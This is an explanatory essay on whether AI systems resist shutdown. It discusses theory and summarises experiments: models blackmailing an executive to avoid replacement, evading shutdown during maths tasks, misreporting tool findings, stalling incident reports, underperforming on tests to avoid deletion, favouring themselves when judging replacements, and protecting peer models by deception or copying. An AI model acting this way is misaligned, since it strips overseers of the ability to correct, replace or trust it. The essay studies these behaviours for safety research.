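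A request can change the agent's choice by changing its beliefs. Suppose finishing a job is worth 10 units, stopping is worth 4, and a disaster is worth −1,000. If the agent thinks carrying on has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster, carrying on is worth about 9. An urgent request to stop might raise its estimate to 5%, which would make carrying on worth about −40. The robot in the off-switch game reasons this way. An agent may also value respecting the request in itself. It then no longer meets Thornley's sixth condition, because for such an agent ignoring a request is different from never having received one.

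Both answers assume that the agent cares about what people want or about the disaster they fear. Thorstad accepts this, and says that anyone who expects agents not to care needs to argue for it. Another difficulty is that even an agent that obeys every shutdown request may try to avoid receiving one, just as a dog that always obeys "drop it" but would rather eat has a reason to hide his find before anyone sees it. Both Thornley's and Thorstad's definitions of the problem rule out such avoidance. An agent has a reason to want to hear requests if it treats them as useful information, but not if it merely prefers to obey them.

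### What the proposed fix costs

Thorstad also argues that agents like Thornley's would perform worse. Carissa Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, have trained agents in small grid worlds to collect coins without favouring runs of any particular length. They measure how useful an agent is by

$$\text{Usefulness}(\pi) = \sum_{l} \Pr(L=l \mid \pi)\, \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}(C \mid L=l)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*_l}(C \mid L=l)}$$

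Here *C* is the number of coins, *L* is the length of the run, and π\*ₗ is the best policy for a run of length *l*. The measure compares an agent only with the best possible result for a run of the same length. Suppose a short run leaves time for one coin and a long run for nine, and the agent can choose between them. An ordinary agent chooses the long run and collects nine. A neutral agent chooses each length half the time and collects five on average, yet both get a perfect score of 1. Thorstad points out that the neutral agent's loss has no upper limit, since the long run could offer any number of coins. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from everyday usefulness.

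Part of this loss is intended, because an agent that reliably chose longer runs would have a reason to stop people from ending them. But some ways of extending a run are harmless. If running out of battery counted as a shutdown, a can-collecting robot with these preferences would have no reason to go out of its way to recharge.

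## How reasoning from an AI's interests misleads

The theorems on shutdown predict what a system will do from its goal, options and information. People usually imagine being the system instead, ask what they would want, and expect the system to do that. Yudkowsky, in *Anthropomorphic Optimism* (2008), describes this mistake as relying on "the black box of your brain" to predict something that works very differently inside. This method works fairly well for predicting other people, whose brains resemble ours, but it can fail at several steps with AI systems.

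### Feelings, behaviour and goals

A system without an emotion can still do what people do when they feel it, though some people reason that it won't. The law professor Peter Salib gives an example in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). Researchers penalized game-playing programs whenever their characters were killed. When the programs were about to lose, they used complicated sequences of actions to crash the game. We would call a human player who did this a sore loser, but the programs did it because a crashed game never reached the "game over" screen. Russell used his coffee robot to argue against LeCun that an emotion is only one possible cause of a behaviour.

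The opposite error is to infer an emotion from a goal. In the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the computer HAL 9000 pleads with the astronaut dismantling it and says it is afraid. Boudry, in an essay for Human Progress, thinks audiences find HAL's fear natural because, until recently, natural selection had produced every goal-directed agent they knew. But HAL's mission, like the coffee robot's task, would give it a reason to stay on only while it was needed for the mission, and that reason doesn't involve fear.

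### What counts as the same system

Someone may be right that a system will protect something and wrong about what. A person has one body and one continuous set of memories, so "my survival" rarely needs explaining. A language model has no such obvious boundary. The "self" could be its weights (the numbers that training produced), one running copy, or the character it plays, and ordinary events affect these differently:

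| Event | Weights | Running copy | Character |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user ends a chat for good | Stay the same | Stops | Can return in another chat |
| Developers train the model further | Change | Stops when they install the new version | May or may not change |
| The company retires the model but keeps the file | Stay the same, unused | Stops | Disappears unless another model plays it |
| A new model takes over the same character | Stay the same, unused | Stops | Continues |

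So a prediction that a model "will resist being replaced" is incomplete unless it specifies which of these the model would protect. The model may protect none of them if a successor would serve its goal just as well. Salib makes a similar point about whether an AI should turn itself into a more capable system. His argument depends on whether the AI's goal would survive the change, and he sets aside the philosophical question of whether it would still be the same system.

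### Gratitude and returned favours

An AI system may also harm its makers, though people tend to assume it would treat them well because it owes them its existence. In one of Salib's stories, a paperclip-making system builds a more powerful system to collect the world's steel. Who built the new system has no bearing on how much steel it collects, so it starts to take apart the hardware its creator runs on. When the creator tries to disable it, the new system destroys the creator.

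Boudry criticizes a milder version of this hope, the commentator Noah Smith's suggestion that AIs that had taken over might be "pretty nice to us" and keep people as well-cared-for pets. People keep pets because they enjoy their company, and high intelligence doesn't by itself produce that enjoyment.

A system can return favours without gratitude. A purchasing program might pay a supplier promptly because it will need more parts next month. After its last order, it would no longer have that reason, though a grateful customer might still pay on time. Developers could also train a system to treat its benefactors well, but then a prediction that it will do so depends on the training, not on what anyone in its position would feel.

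### Foxes, beetles and hens

Yudkowsky is mainly concerned with another mistake, expecting a powerful optimizer to find the solution that a decent person would. He gives the example of some biologists before 1966, who believed that predators limited their own breeding to avoid exhausting their prey. They reasoned that foxes would starve if they ate every rabbit, so groups of foxes that limited their breeding should outlast groups that didn't. Biologists call this process group selection.

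The difficulty is that foxes with many cubs also eat the rabbits that the restrained foxes leave. Restraint spreads only if enough of the benefit goes to other foxes that carry the same gene:

$$\frac{C}{B} < F_{ST}$$

Here *C* is how much a fox loses through restraint, *B* is how much its neighbours gain, and *F*ₛₜ measures how closely related neighbours are, compared with the population as a whole. If a fox gives up one cub and saves four of its neighbours' cubs, *C*/*B* is 0.25, so the neighbours have to be about as closely related as half-siblings. Few wild populations are likely to meet such a condition.

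In 1976 the biologist Michael Wade published an experiment that imposed group selection on flour beetles in the laboratory. He kept the beetles in separate groups and let only some groups found new ones. In one treatment he chose the groups with the most adults, and in another the groups with the fewest. After nine rounds, the groups selected for large size averaged 178 beetles and those selected for small size averaged 20, according to Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues (2014), in *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*.

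The small groups had become small because adults had evolved to eat eggs and larvae, especially female larvae, not because they had evolved restraint. Goldsby and colleagues note that cannibalism was more common in the beetles selected for small groups and less common in those selected for large ones.

Yudkowsky also explains why the biologists didn't think of this. Someone whose tribe was running out of food might propose that each couple have only one child, but would never think of having everyone produce as many children as possible and then eat each other's daughters. Human brains save time by not generating options that the person would rank very low. That ranking reflects the person's own preferences, and selection among beetles has no such filter. The biologists also found arguments that restraint would make foxes fitter, so they could believe they were reasoning about natural selection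 when they were describing what they would have done.

Group selection sometimes works. *Abundant empirical evidence of multilevel selection revealed by a bibliometric review* (2026) counts 280 studies that found selection acting at more than one level, although selection at the higher level was not always stronger.

Always expecting the cruel solution would also be a mistake. ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection* describes how the animal breeder William Muir tried to raise egg production in caged hens. When he bred from the best layer in each cage, production fell because he was selecting hens that did well by attacking their neighbours. When he bred from every hen in the best cages, production rose by 160% in six generations and the hens became peaceful. According to the 2026 review, deaths among these hens fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the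 sixth.

An optimist would have been wrong about the beetles, and a pessimist about Muir's second flock. A better method is to list everything that would score well on the criterion, including things no decent person would suggest. If a hospital trains an AI system to reduce complaints, for example, better care would score well, but so would making the complaint form hard to find.

### Salib's argument that AI would not improve itself

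Salib reasons from an AI system's standpoint much more carefully than most. Many accounts of AI risk assume that a system able to improve itself would do so, since greater ability helps with almost any goal. He answers that an improved system would threaten the original for the same reasons that advanced AI threatens people. His argument has five steps:

1. A system that builds a more capable one cannot count on it to have the same goal.
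2. A more capable system with a different goal would compete with the original and might destroy it.
3. A system able to improve itself will probably recognize this danger before it can make a successor share its goal.
4. It will therefore put off improving itself until it can.
5. If there are several such systems, they can cooperate to hold back.

His main example supports the first step. Suppose people reward a system for making paperclips, and it comes to value bending metal into paperclip shapes. It then trains a successor with the same reward. The successor discovers that casting paperclips is faster and comes to value casting. It makes more paperclips but bends less metal, so it fails by the first system's standard. The first system can copy the reward function, but it can't copy its own goal separately, because training has spread that goal across billions of parameters in a form nobody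 knows how to read.

For the third step, Salib argues that easier abilities usually appear first. Most people can understand the danger of a misaligned AI, few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. He expects machines to gain these abilities in the same order and predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly human ability, at least if AI systems can influence it. For the last step, he suggests that AI systems might cooperate by showing each other their code, and that exact copies could predict one another's choices.

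Models have since taken on a growing share of AI research, and progress has continued. This is only weak evidence against Salib's argument, because people direct that research and decide which systems to train.

Salib says that words like "fear" are metaphors and that his argument doesn't require AI systems to have real mental states. He is right about the metal-bending example, where the system needs only a goal about metal and a prediction of what its successor would do. It doesn't have to care about its own survival, and Salib accepts that it might "gladly" make way for a successor that perfectly shared its priorities.

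Other parts of the argument require the system to care about itself. Salib says that even exact copies would be rivals if each aimed to maximize the metal that *it* bends. He thinks such self-referential goals are the likely default, because training has to reward a system for its own actions. But, as with the coffee robot, such rewards don't determine the system's final goal. Salib also suggests that AI systems would have a reason to obstruct human research, because people stop running obsolete models. A system would have that reason only if it valued continuing to run, or if the newer model wouldn't serve its goal.

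Attributing fear to a system can also obscure the calculation behind its choice. Suppose the first system bends a million tonnes of metal a year. A successor would bend a billion tonnes a year if it shared the goal and none if it didn't. Even if the chance of a shared goal is only 1%, building the successor yields an average of ten million tonnes a year, ten times as much as not building it. A system that maximizes the expected amount of bent metal would therefore build the successor, whereas a frightened person would refuse a gamble with a 99% chance of ruin.

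Salib could reply that the system has a third option, which is to wait until it has solved alignment and then build the successor safely. Waiting is better if the delay does little to set back the system's goal, but worse if people are likely to retrain or replace the system in the meantime. So knowing that the system has a goal and is aware of the danger isn't enough to predict that it will pause. We also need to know how it treats risk and how long it expects to have before people intervene.

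### When it is legitimate to talk about wants

People can still say that a chess program wants to win. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defends this way of talking in *Intentional Systems* (1971), where he describes three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. From the physical stance, one traces the energy through its circuits, which is possible in principle but hopeless in practice. From the design stance, one works through its program, but by 1971 the best chess programs were already too complex for even their designers to predict this way. From the intentional stance, one assumes that the computer has certain goals and information, then works out the most rational move.

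Dennett thinks it makes no difference whether the computer really has beliefs and desires. We reach the same prediction whether we talk about its beliefs or its store of information. He applies the method to imaginary creatures on a distant planet and calls this "conceptually innocent anthropomorphizing" because it assumes only that the creatures are rational, perceive things and act, not that they share human hopes, pleasures or attitudes.

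Dennett adds that such creatures wouldn't normally desire their own destruction. This is reasonable for his aliens because he supposes that natural selection produced them. But Goldstein and Robinson's proposal for a system that seeks its own shutdown shows that it doesn't follow from rationality alone.

The intentional stance also gives bad predictions if the observer attributes the wrong goal to the system. Salib describes an experiment in which researchers rewarded a system only for opening chests, and each key could open one chest. There were always more chests than keys during training, so it made sense to collect every key. When the researchers then provided twice as many keys as chests, the system still collected every key. An observer who assumed that it wanted what it had been rewarded for would have expected it to ignore the spare keys. Anyone who says that a system wants something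 should therefore check whether it still pursues that thing when circumstances change.

### Language models as players of characters

A language model predicts which word, or part of a word, is likely to come next in a text. If the text begins by introducing a helpful assistant, a likely continuation is something a helpful assistant would say. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) therefore describes a chatbot as playing a character, and applies words such as "believes" and "wants" to the character rather than to the model.

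In one of their examples, a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup might confidently say that France are the champions. A person who said this would be lying or honestly mistaken, but on their account the model is neither. It is playing the part of a well-informed person speaking in 2018.

The comparison with an actor is imperfect because an actor knows in advance which part to play. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate the difference with the game of twenty questions. Suppose a chatbot says it has thought of one of 1,000 possible objects, and each answer rules out half of those remaining. After five answers, about 31 objects remain, and the model hasn't chosen any of them. If the player asks for the object and then has the chatbot generate its reply again, it may name a different object that also fits all five answers. Similarly, a conversation narrows the range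 of characters the model might be playing without necessarily reducing it to one.

Shanahan and colleagues say that the underlying model has no agenda of its own and that a chatbot is "role-play all the way down". On this view, people who trick a polite chatbot into making threats have led it to play a different character rather than discovered its true self.

They think role-play can still do harm. Science fiction contains many AI systems that attack people to protect themselves, so a suitable prompt can lead a model to play one. If the model can also send email, they write, the distinction between playing an agent that acts for itself and being one "starts to look a little moot". A person who receives a threat has to deal with it even if the model that sent it was playing a role.

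Their account deals with base models, which have not yet been trained with rewards. Such training might strengthen a habit so much that it appears in almost every character the model plays, and then the choice of character would explain less. Models can also keep hidden notes. Shanahan and colleagues acknowledge that a chatbot could commit to one answer by writing down its secret object at the start of the game. An agent that recorded a plan this way might stick to it through a long task.

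### When avoiding human comparisons misleads

In a well-known test, Anthropic's model Claude played an email assistant at a fictional company. It learned that an executive planned to replace it, found evidence that he was having an affair, and threatened to expose him unless he cancelled the plan. Boudry explains this as role-play and isn't alarmed by it, because the scenario contained so many hints that blackmail was the obvious way to continue the story. But he concedes that models have learned from text full of human lies and manipulation, and that their ability to imitate this is reason enough not to give them unrestricted access to anyone's email or bank account.

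Refusing every human comparison can also lead to bad predictions. Someone who reasoned that Claude had nothing to lose might have expected it to accept its replacement. They would have made a better prediction by asking what a cornered employee in a thriller would do, even if they wrongly concluded that Claude was afraid.

Blackmail is common in writing about office intrigue, so a model trained on that writing has many examples to imitate. Comparisons with humans should be less reliable in situations that people never face, such as running as 1,000 copies at once. They may also become less reliable as reward training moves a model further from the text it first learned from.

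The explanation still matters when two people make the same prediction. If Claude was following the cues of a story, removing those cues should make the blackmail less likely. If it was protecting a task, guaranteeing that its replacement would do the task equally well should make the blackmail less likely.

### Restating a claim without mental words

You can check a prediction about what an AI system will do by replacing the mental words with a description of what the system steers toward, what information it has and what actions it can take, then seeing whether the prediction still follows. For a language model, the description also includes what it learned from and what its prompt contains.

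| Claim | Restated | Does the prediction survive? |
|---|---|---|
| "The robot wants to live, so it will block its off switch." | Coffee is less likely to arrive if the robot stops, and blocking the switch costs little. | Yes, unless something else would deliver the coffee |
| "The AI has no ego, so it will let us switch it off." | The system has no goal that concerns itself. | No, because being switched off could still interfere with another goal |
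| "The AI will be grateful to its makers." | The system steers toward outcomes that are good for the people who built it. | Only if there is evidence that it does |
| "The chatbot is scared, so it will beg." | The prompt resembles stories in which a threatened machine begs. | Yes, but this doesn't show that anything is scared |

A prediction can pass this test and still be wrong. "The system steers toward open chests" contains no mental words, but it would have led to the wrong prediction about the spare keys.

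## Whether language models resist shutdown for themselves or for their task

When Claude threatened to expose an executive who planned to replace it, it may have been protecting itself, protecting the work it had to do, or continuing a story about a machine facing replacement. The threat would look the same in each case, so since 2025 researchers have tried to tell these explanations apart by changing one detail of a situation at a time, such as whether anyone else can finish the model's work.

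### Blackmail and unfinished maths problems

The blackmail test comes from a 2025 study by Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic, who tested models from several developers. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SURVIVAL*, report that a threat of replacement was enough to produce harmful behaviour in that study. A conflict between a model's goal and its company's new direction was also enough, and led models to leak confidential documents. The first result suggests that models protect themselves, and the second suggests that they protect a goal. Adding rules to the models' standing instructions made blackmail rarer but didn't prevent it.

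Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organization, tested 13 models in a more ordinary situation, solving a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models received a notice that asking for the next problem would shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer further problems. According to Thorstad's summary of the study's 2026 version, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4) resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

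At first, the researchers did not tell these models to accept shutdown. When they added that instruction, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when they told it to allow the shutdown even if this interrupted its task. Its rate fell to 2% only when they added that the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

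### What clearer instructions removed

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda ran a similar experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro, described in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They used a stricter measure, counting the model as compliant only if it immediately asked for the next problem, which triggered its shutdown. Without an advance warning, Gemini complied 7% of the time. Much of its other behavior was fairly innocent, such as trying to save its results or hand in its answers early.

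When researchers warned Gemini that it might receive a shutdown message and must comply, it complied 84% of the time. In the remaining cases, its written reasoning mentioned a need to finish the maths task or at least not lose the work it had done. The researchers then told Gemini that shutting down mattered more than the maths and explained what complying involved. With these instructions, it complied in all 1,000 runs.

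They also tried to provoke a survival instinct by telling Gemini that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. Gemini still complied in all 1,000 runs, and o3 and o4-mini complied in all of their roughly 500 runs each. In another test, they went back to the unclear instructions but asked for the shutdown only after the model had submitted its answers. All three models complied every time. A model that valued its own continuation would have had as much reason to resist after the task as during it.

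Zero failures in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%. A model could also have a mild preference for staying on but give it up whenever it receives a clear order. Google DeepMind accepts both points and concludes only that this set-up is too sensitive to wording to reveal such a preference. Its researchers found that Palisade's clarified instructions worked less well than their own, which explains most of the disagreement between the two groups.

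The models may not have treated the threat as real either. In a third of the runs where Gemini didn't comply, it produced text questioning whether the shutdown message was part of the real puzzle. Gemini failed to comply less often when it was warned in advance, but 89% of those failures included the same question.

### Narrow and general instrumental convergence

In the discussion under the post, Nanda distinguishes two things people might mean by instrumental convergence. In the narrow kind, a model resists shutdown because shutdown would stop it from finishing its task. In the general kind, reinforcement learning has given the model a tendency to preserve itself whenever it has the choice, even if instructions can override that tendency. He thinks the narrow kind and ordinary instruction-following fully explain the maths experiment. The general kind might also exist, but he no longer counts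 this experiment as evidence for it.

Another commenter replies that the narrow kind is what people have worried about all along. Staying on helps with many tasks, so a model can work this out each time someone gives it one. Clear instructions can suppress one such behaviour, but nobody can list every harmful thing that might help with a task. The commenter also expects this reasoning to become stronger as developers train models on longer tasks.

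They disagree more about the danger than about the cause, since both think the models resisted shutdown because of the task, as the coffee robot did when it had no reliable replacement. The distinction matters most in practice if training gives a model a goal that its users didn't, because an instruction to put shutdown ahead of the user's task might not override that goal.

Most shutdown experiments can't test whether a model resists for itself or for its task, because they supply the goal in the prompt. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which sends shutdown requests to seven models during software engineering tasks, acknowledges this limit and suggests that agents with misaligned goals from training may resist more. It also measures only what happens after a request arrives, so an agent that persuaded its operator never to send one would get a perfect score.

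### The SURVAIVAL benchmark

Zhang and colleagues' own experiment covers far more situations. In each one, a simulated person raises a problem with an AI agent, such as faulty dose checks by an agent in a hospital pharmacy. The agent investigates with its tools and finds that the right response, filing an incident report, will lead to its own deactivation. The person then leaves the decision to the agent and stays silent.

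The benchmark has 46 basic scenarios. For each of 12 of them, the researchers wrote eight variants that each reduce one pressure on the agent, for a total of 142 scenarios. They ran 15 models from six developers through 6,944 episodes. They used two language models to judge how the agent behaved, and fixed rules to check from its record of tool use whether the step the person needed had happened.

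Agents showed self-preservation in 26.4% of episodes. The definition includes agents that protest and then comply, but in 70% of the self-preservation cases, or about 18% of all episodes, the necessary step never happened.

Rates varied widely around the average. Google's Gemini 4 Argon showed self-preservation in 4% of episodes, and its older Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 64%. Claude Haiku 5.5 had one of the highest rates, at 61%, while Claude Opus 5.5, from the same developer, had one of the lowest.

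Models with similar rates can also behave differently. Gemini 3.1 Pro acted covertly in 55% of its cases, for example by misreporting what a tool had found, and directly interfered with the change in 46%. Claude Haiku 5.5 did either in only a few per cent of its cases. It mostly stalled, and in 43% of its cases it handed the decision back to the person. Zhang and colleagues count handing it back as delay because the person had already delegated the decision, though they accept that asking again can be reasonable.

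### Why an agent's stated reasons are weak evidence

The simplest way to find out what an agent is protecting is to look at the reasons it gives, though these may have little to do with what caused its behaviour. In the episodes with self-preservation, agents most often cited their own fate (37%), followed by the task (30%) and other people (19%).

The agents' statements often didn't match their actions. In 35% of the cases the agent promised to take the step but never did, and in another 9% it said it had taken a step when it hadn't. The agents' explanations of why they acted may therefore be unreliable too.

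Three models left records of their private reasoning, the text they generate before replying. One of them, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, showed self-preservation in 79 of its recorded episodes. In 35 of these, its reasoning was mainly about its own survival. It told the person so in only 17 of those 35, so its replies alone would understate how often it reasoned this way.

Private reasoning is better evidence, though it can also be incomplete. In all three models, self-preservation was much more common when the model treated survival as a consideration in its reasoning (59% to 73% of episodes) than when it mentioned survival and dismissed it (14% to 20%). The reasoning and the behaviour are therefore correlated, but a model that was going to resist anyway might still produce survival talk as a justification.

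### Matched pairs

Researchers can avoid relying on what the agent says by using matched pairs of scenarios. The two scenarios in a pair require the same decision but differ in who bears the loss. If the agent is protecting itself, it should resist more when the loss falls on it. Zhang and colleagues built four such pairs.

| What counted as self-preservation | One version | The other version |
|---|---|---|
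| Answering a knowledge test wrongly on purpose | A high score leads to the agent's replacement and deletion: 24% | The score changes nothing: 5% |
| Mislabelling transcripts for training a deception detector | The detector will monitor the agent: 21% | It will monitor another agent or a human employee: 7% |
| Refusing to uninstall itself and delete its memory | The memory holds nothing irreplaceable: 10% | It holds a clinic's only copy of some notes: 54% |
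| Protecting a service that a cost cut should remove | The service is the agent: 51% | The service is an ordinary tool: 64% |

The first two pairs show that some agents act differently when their own future is at stake. The knowledge test is especially informative because the agent had no large unfinished task to protect. It could still have removed itself from consideration for some other purpose, such as helping users it expected a successor to serve badly. But the 19-point gap is hard to explain by unclear instructions alone.

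In the clinic scenario, the agent only had to tell someone about the notes. The researchers counted cases where it kept or copied its memory because this went further than necessary. But the agents were mostly protecting the clinic, since the threat to them was the same in both versions and can't explain the rise from 10% to 54%.

The cost-cut pair shows why these tests need a comparison. Someone who saw only the first version would report that agents broke the rules to save themselves 51% of the time. But agents broke the rules to protect an ordinary tool 64% of the time, and none of them mentioned their own fate. The difference isn't statistically significant, so it doesn't show that agents care more about tools than about themselves.

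### Lower stakes and a better fallback

The variants of the 12 basic scenarios provide a second test. In the basic version, the agent faces permanent deletion, and the fallback has only about a 30% chance of covering its work. Reducing the threat should matter most to an agent that protects itself, and improving the fallback should matter most to one that protects its task. The table shows, as a share of all episodes, how often agents resisted and how often they gave each reason.

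| Change to the scenario | Agent cites its own fate | Agent cites the task |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 10% | 12% |
| The agent faces restrictions instead of deletion | 3% | 12% |
| Something else covers the agent's work | 10% | 6% |
| The person asks for each step in turn | 10% | 6% |
| The person puts the safety of others first | 11% | 6% |

Restricting the agent instead of deleting it was the only one of the eight changes that significantly reduced the cases in which the agent cited its own fate. It left the other cases unchanged. It also cut the share of episodes in which self-preservation blocked the necessary step, from 24% to 12%.

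A reliable fallback had the opposite effect, as the coffee calculation would predict. It halved the cases that cited the task, while those that cited the agent's own fate stayed at 10%. The private reasoning of gpt-oss-120b also fits these results. It mentioned the model's own survival in 4% of episodes when the agent faced only restrictions, and in 45% to 67% under every other condition.

These results make the stated reasons more credible, because the two kinds of case respond to different changes. But the results come from 12 scenarios that share one plot, and the models again differ in ways that the averages don't show. Lowering the stakes cut the share of blocked steps by 39 percentage points for Claude Haiku 5.5, while none of the eight changes had more than a slight effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

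### Judging one's own replacement

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, change the model's role instead of the threat. They show a model the test scores of two AI systems, one in use and a candidate to replace it that scores up to 5 percentage points higher on average. They tell the model that it is the system in use in one version and the candidate in the other, then ask whether the replacement should go ahead.

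A model can reasonably recommend either keeping the current system or switching to the candidate, because a small improvement may not justify the switch. But its answer shouldn't depend on which system it is. Migliarini and colleagues measure how often a model rejects the switch when it is the current system but recommends it when it is the candidate. Across 1,000 scenarios, the rate ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4 that answers without reasoning first. It was above 40% for 13 of the 23 models.

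A model that chose at random would produce this pattern a quarter of the time and the reverse pattern just as often. The reverse was extremely rare, so chance doesn't explain the result. The models favoured their own side most when the candidate was less than 2 points better than the current system. In the role of the current system, they cited risks and switching costs that nobody had mentioned, but they dismissed the same costs when they were the candidate.

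Migliarini and colleagues call this self-preservation, but a candidate that argues for its own installation isn't in place yet, so it has nothing to preserve. The models may have been arguing for whichever side the prompt assigned them. That would still be a bias in their own favor, and a dangerous one in a system that decides whether to keep itself, but it needn't come from a wish to go on existing.

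More reasoning reduced the bias. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b showed it in 69.8% of scenarios at its lowest reasoning setting and 37.9% at its highest. This fits a quick response to the assigned role, which the model can correct by comparing the numbers, better than it fits a settled goal of survival. An agent with such a goal should pursue it at least as well after more thought. Describing the successor as a continuation of the model also reduced the bias, while describing it as a competitor increased it.

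### Protecting other models

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Yujin Potter and colleagues tested whether models protect each other. They gave a model a task that could lead to another model's shutdown, such as assessing that model's work, and let it learn about their past interactions. All eight models they tested sometimes protected the other model without being told to, by giving misleading information, interfering with the shutdown or trying to copy the other model elsewhere.

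The models more often protected peers that had cooperated with them, at rates of up to 99% in some conditions, but they also protected peers that they recognized as uncooperative. Self-interest doesn't easily explain this, because the models' own futures weren't at stake. The assigned task doesn't explain it either, since protecting the peer meant doing the task badly.

Potter and colleagues gave Fortune (2026) several possible explanations for why models protect other AIs from shutdown. The models may be reproducing human patterns of protecting friends and even strangers, they may have a general aversion to harming other agents, or there may be "something resembling AI solidarity". Solidarity seems the least likely, because models in this set-up protect a human employee from dismissal about as strongly as they protect another AI.

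The models also protected themselves more when a peer was present. It is unclear why, but perhaps a peer makes the scenario more social and so brings out more of the human behaviour in the training data. Whatever the reason, some of what looks like self-preservation may be a concern for agents in general that includes the model itself.

### When a termination notice makes no difference

Results so far suggest that a threat of deletion makes some models resist more, but Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, found no such effect. They gave ten models seven realistic office and computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. For example, an agent could cover a budget shortfall with another team's money without the required approval. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%.

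Telling the agent that its own existence was at stake led to one fewer shortcut in 210 runs. Blocking the official procedure raised the number of shortcuts from 4 to 37 in 210. In two versions that permitted the shortcut, agents took it in 8% of runs when it helped with the task and in 0.5% when it didn't.

The agents' behavior also suggests that they were trying to finish their tasks. The researchers confirmed 83 cases in which an agent took a shortcut to complete its task. In 74 of these, the agent had tried the official procedure first, and in 78 it explained the shortcut by referring to the task.

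Several differences could explain why deletion mattered in one experiment but not the other. Most of the shortcuts in Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' experiment had nothing to do with keeping the agent running, so an agent that feared termination had little to gain from them. Zhang and colleagues' agents were deciding their own fate and could resist just by stalling. The choice of models may also matter. Two Gemini models took two thirds of the shortcuts, and one of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also barely responded to lower stakes in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

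The rates of 5.1% and 26.4% therefore don't measure the same thing, and neither estimates how often agents resist in everyday use.

### The task, or a disposition to protect oneself

When a model has unfinished work and unclear instructions, the best-supported explanation is that it resists shutdown to complete its task. This explanation correctly predicts that resistance will disappear once the work is done, that a good fallback will reduce it, and that agents won't take useless shortcuts. It also assumes the least about the model, which needs only a goal from its prompt and the knowledge that shutdown would interfere with that goal.

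Concern for the task doesn't explain why agents deliberately fail a test to avoid deletion, or why the threat of deletion matters even when the fallback stays the same. A task-focused agent might also respond to lower stakes, since a restricted agent can still do some of its work. If so, the cases that cite the task should also have become rarer, but they didn't. Some models therefore seem disposed to protect themselves regardless of their current task.

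Such a disposition could be much weaker than a final goal of survival, perhaps only a habit of counting deletion against an option. The evidence suggests that a clear order or brief reasoning can often override it. It is also far from universal, since the same benchmark produced rates of 4% and 64%.

### Stories about AI

A model's disposition toward self-preservation could well come from the text it learns from. Anthropic now blames its own model's blackmail on "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", in a post quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*.

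That statement is based on *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which concludes that later training had mostly failed to prevent the behaviour rather than accidentally rewarded it. Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. When the model had to act as an agent in a dramatic situation, it fell back on what it had learned earlier about how an AI in such a story behaves.

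In a related test where the model could sabotage research, it behaved much worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. If the model had been protecting Claude in particular, a different name should have weakened its motive. The result fits better with a model that plays many characters, where safety training has mainly improved the one called Claude. It doesn't show what motivates the other characters.

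The researchers also trained a model on fictional stories about AIs that behave well, together with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail, but the best version of this training reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

This shows that fiction can influence the behaviour, but not that fiction caused it, just as a painkiller can relieve a headache that wasn't caused by a lack of painkillers. Conversations in which an AI gives people thoughtful advice about their ethical dilemmas also reduced misconduct. Three million tokens (word fragments) of these conversations lowered the rate about as much as a set of test-like scenarios 28 times larger. Examples of good conduct in similar scenarios reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%, while examples that also explained the reasons reduced it to about 3%.

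One of Zhang and colleagues' results is also evidence against imitation. Exaggerating the consequences into a disaster reduced the share of blocked steps by 6 percentage points, but it should have increased self-preservation if dramatic cues make a model act like a machine in a thriller. This evidence is only modest, because the exaggeration may have made the scenario less believable or the necessary step more urgent.

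Whether a model believes a situation is real seems to affect its behavior in some tests. Zhang and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail 55.1% of the time when it said the blackmail scenario was real, compared with 6.5% when it said the scenario was a test. In their own experiment, however, two models identified nearly every episode as a probable test and still showed self-preservation in 29% and 48% of episodes.

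### Training data with side effects

A model can also learn to resist shutdown from training data that has no visible connection to shutdown. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to find 6,575 small, ordinary-looking datasets that change a model's behaviour in unexpected ways. The datasets covered eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown.

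Ye and colleagues then asked machine-learning researchers to read some of the datasets and predict their effects. A guess counted as correct if the dataset produced the chosen behaviour, whether or not that was its purpose. The researchers were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Ye and colleagues had selected only eight of the study's 64 datasets for producing shutdown resistance, but 67% of the 64 produced it.

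Ye and colleagues suggest that the extra training removed the model's habit of avoiding questions about shutdown rather than adding a new goal. Before the training, the model often answered these questions with a disclaimer or a stock refusal. Afterwards it was more willing to engage with them, and some of its answers resisted shutdown. If this explanation is right, the resistance does not show that almost any training creates a will to live.

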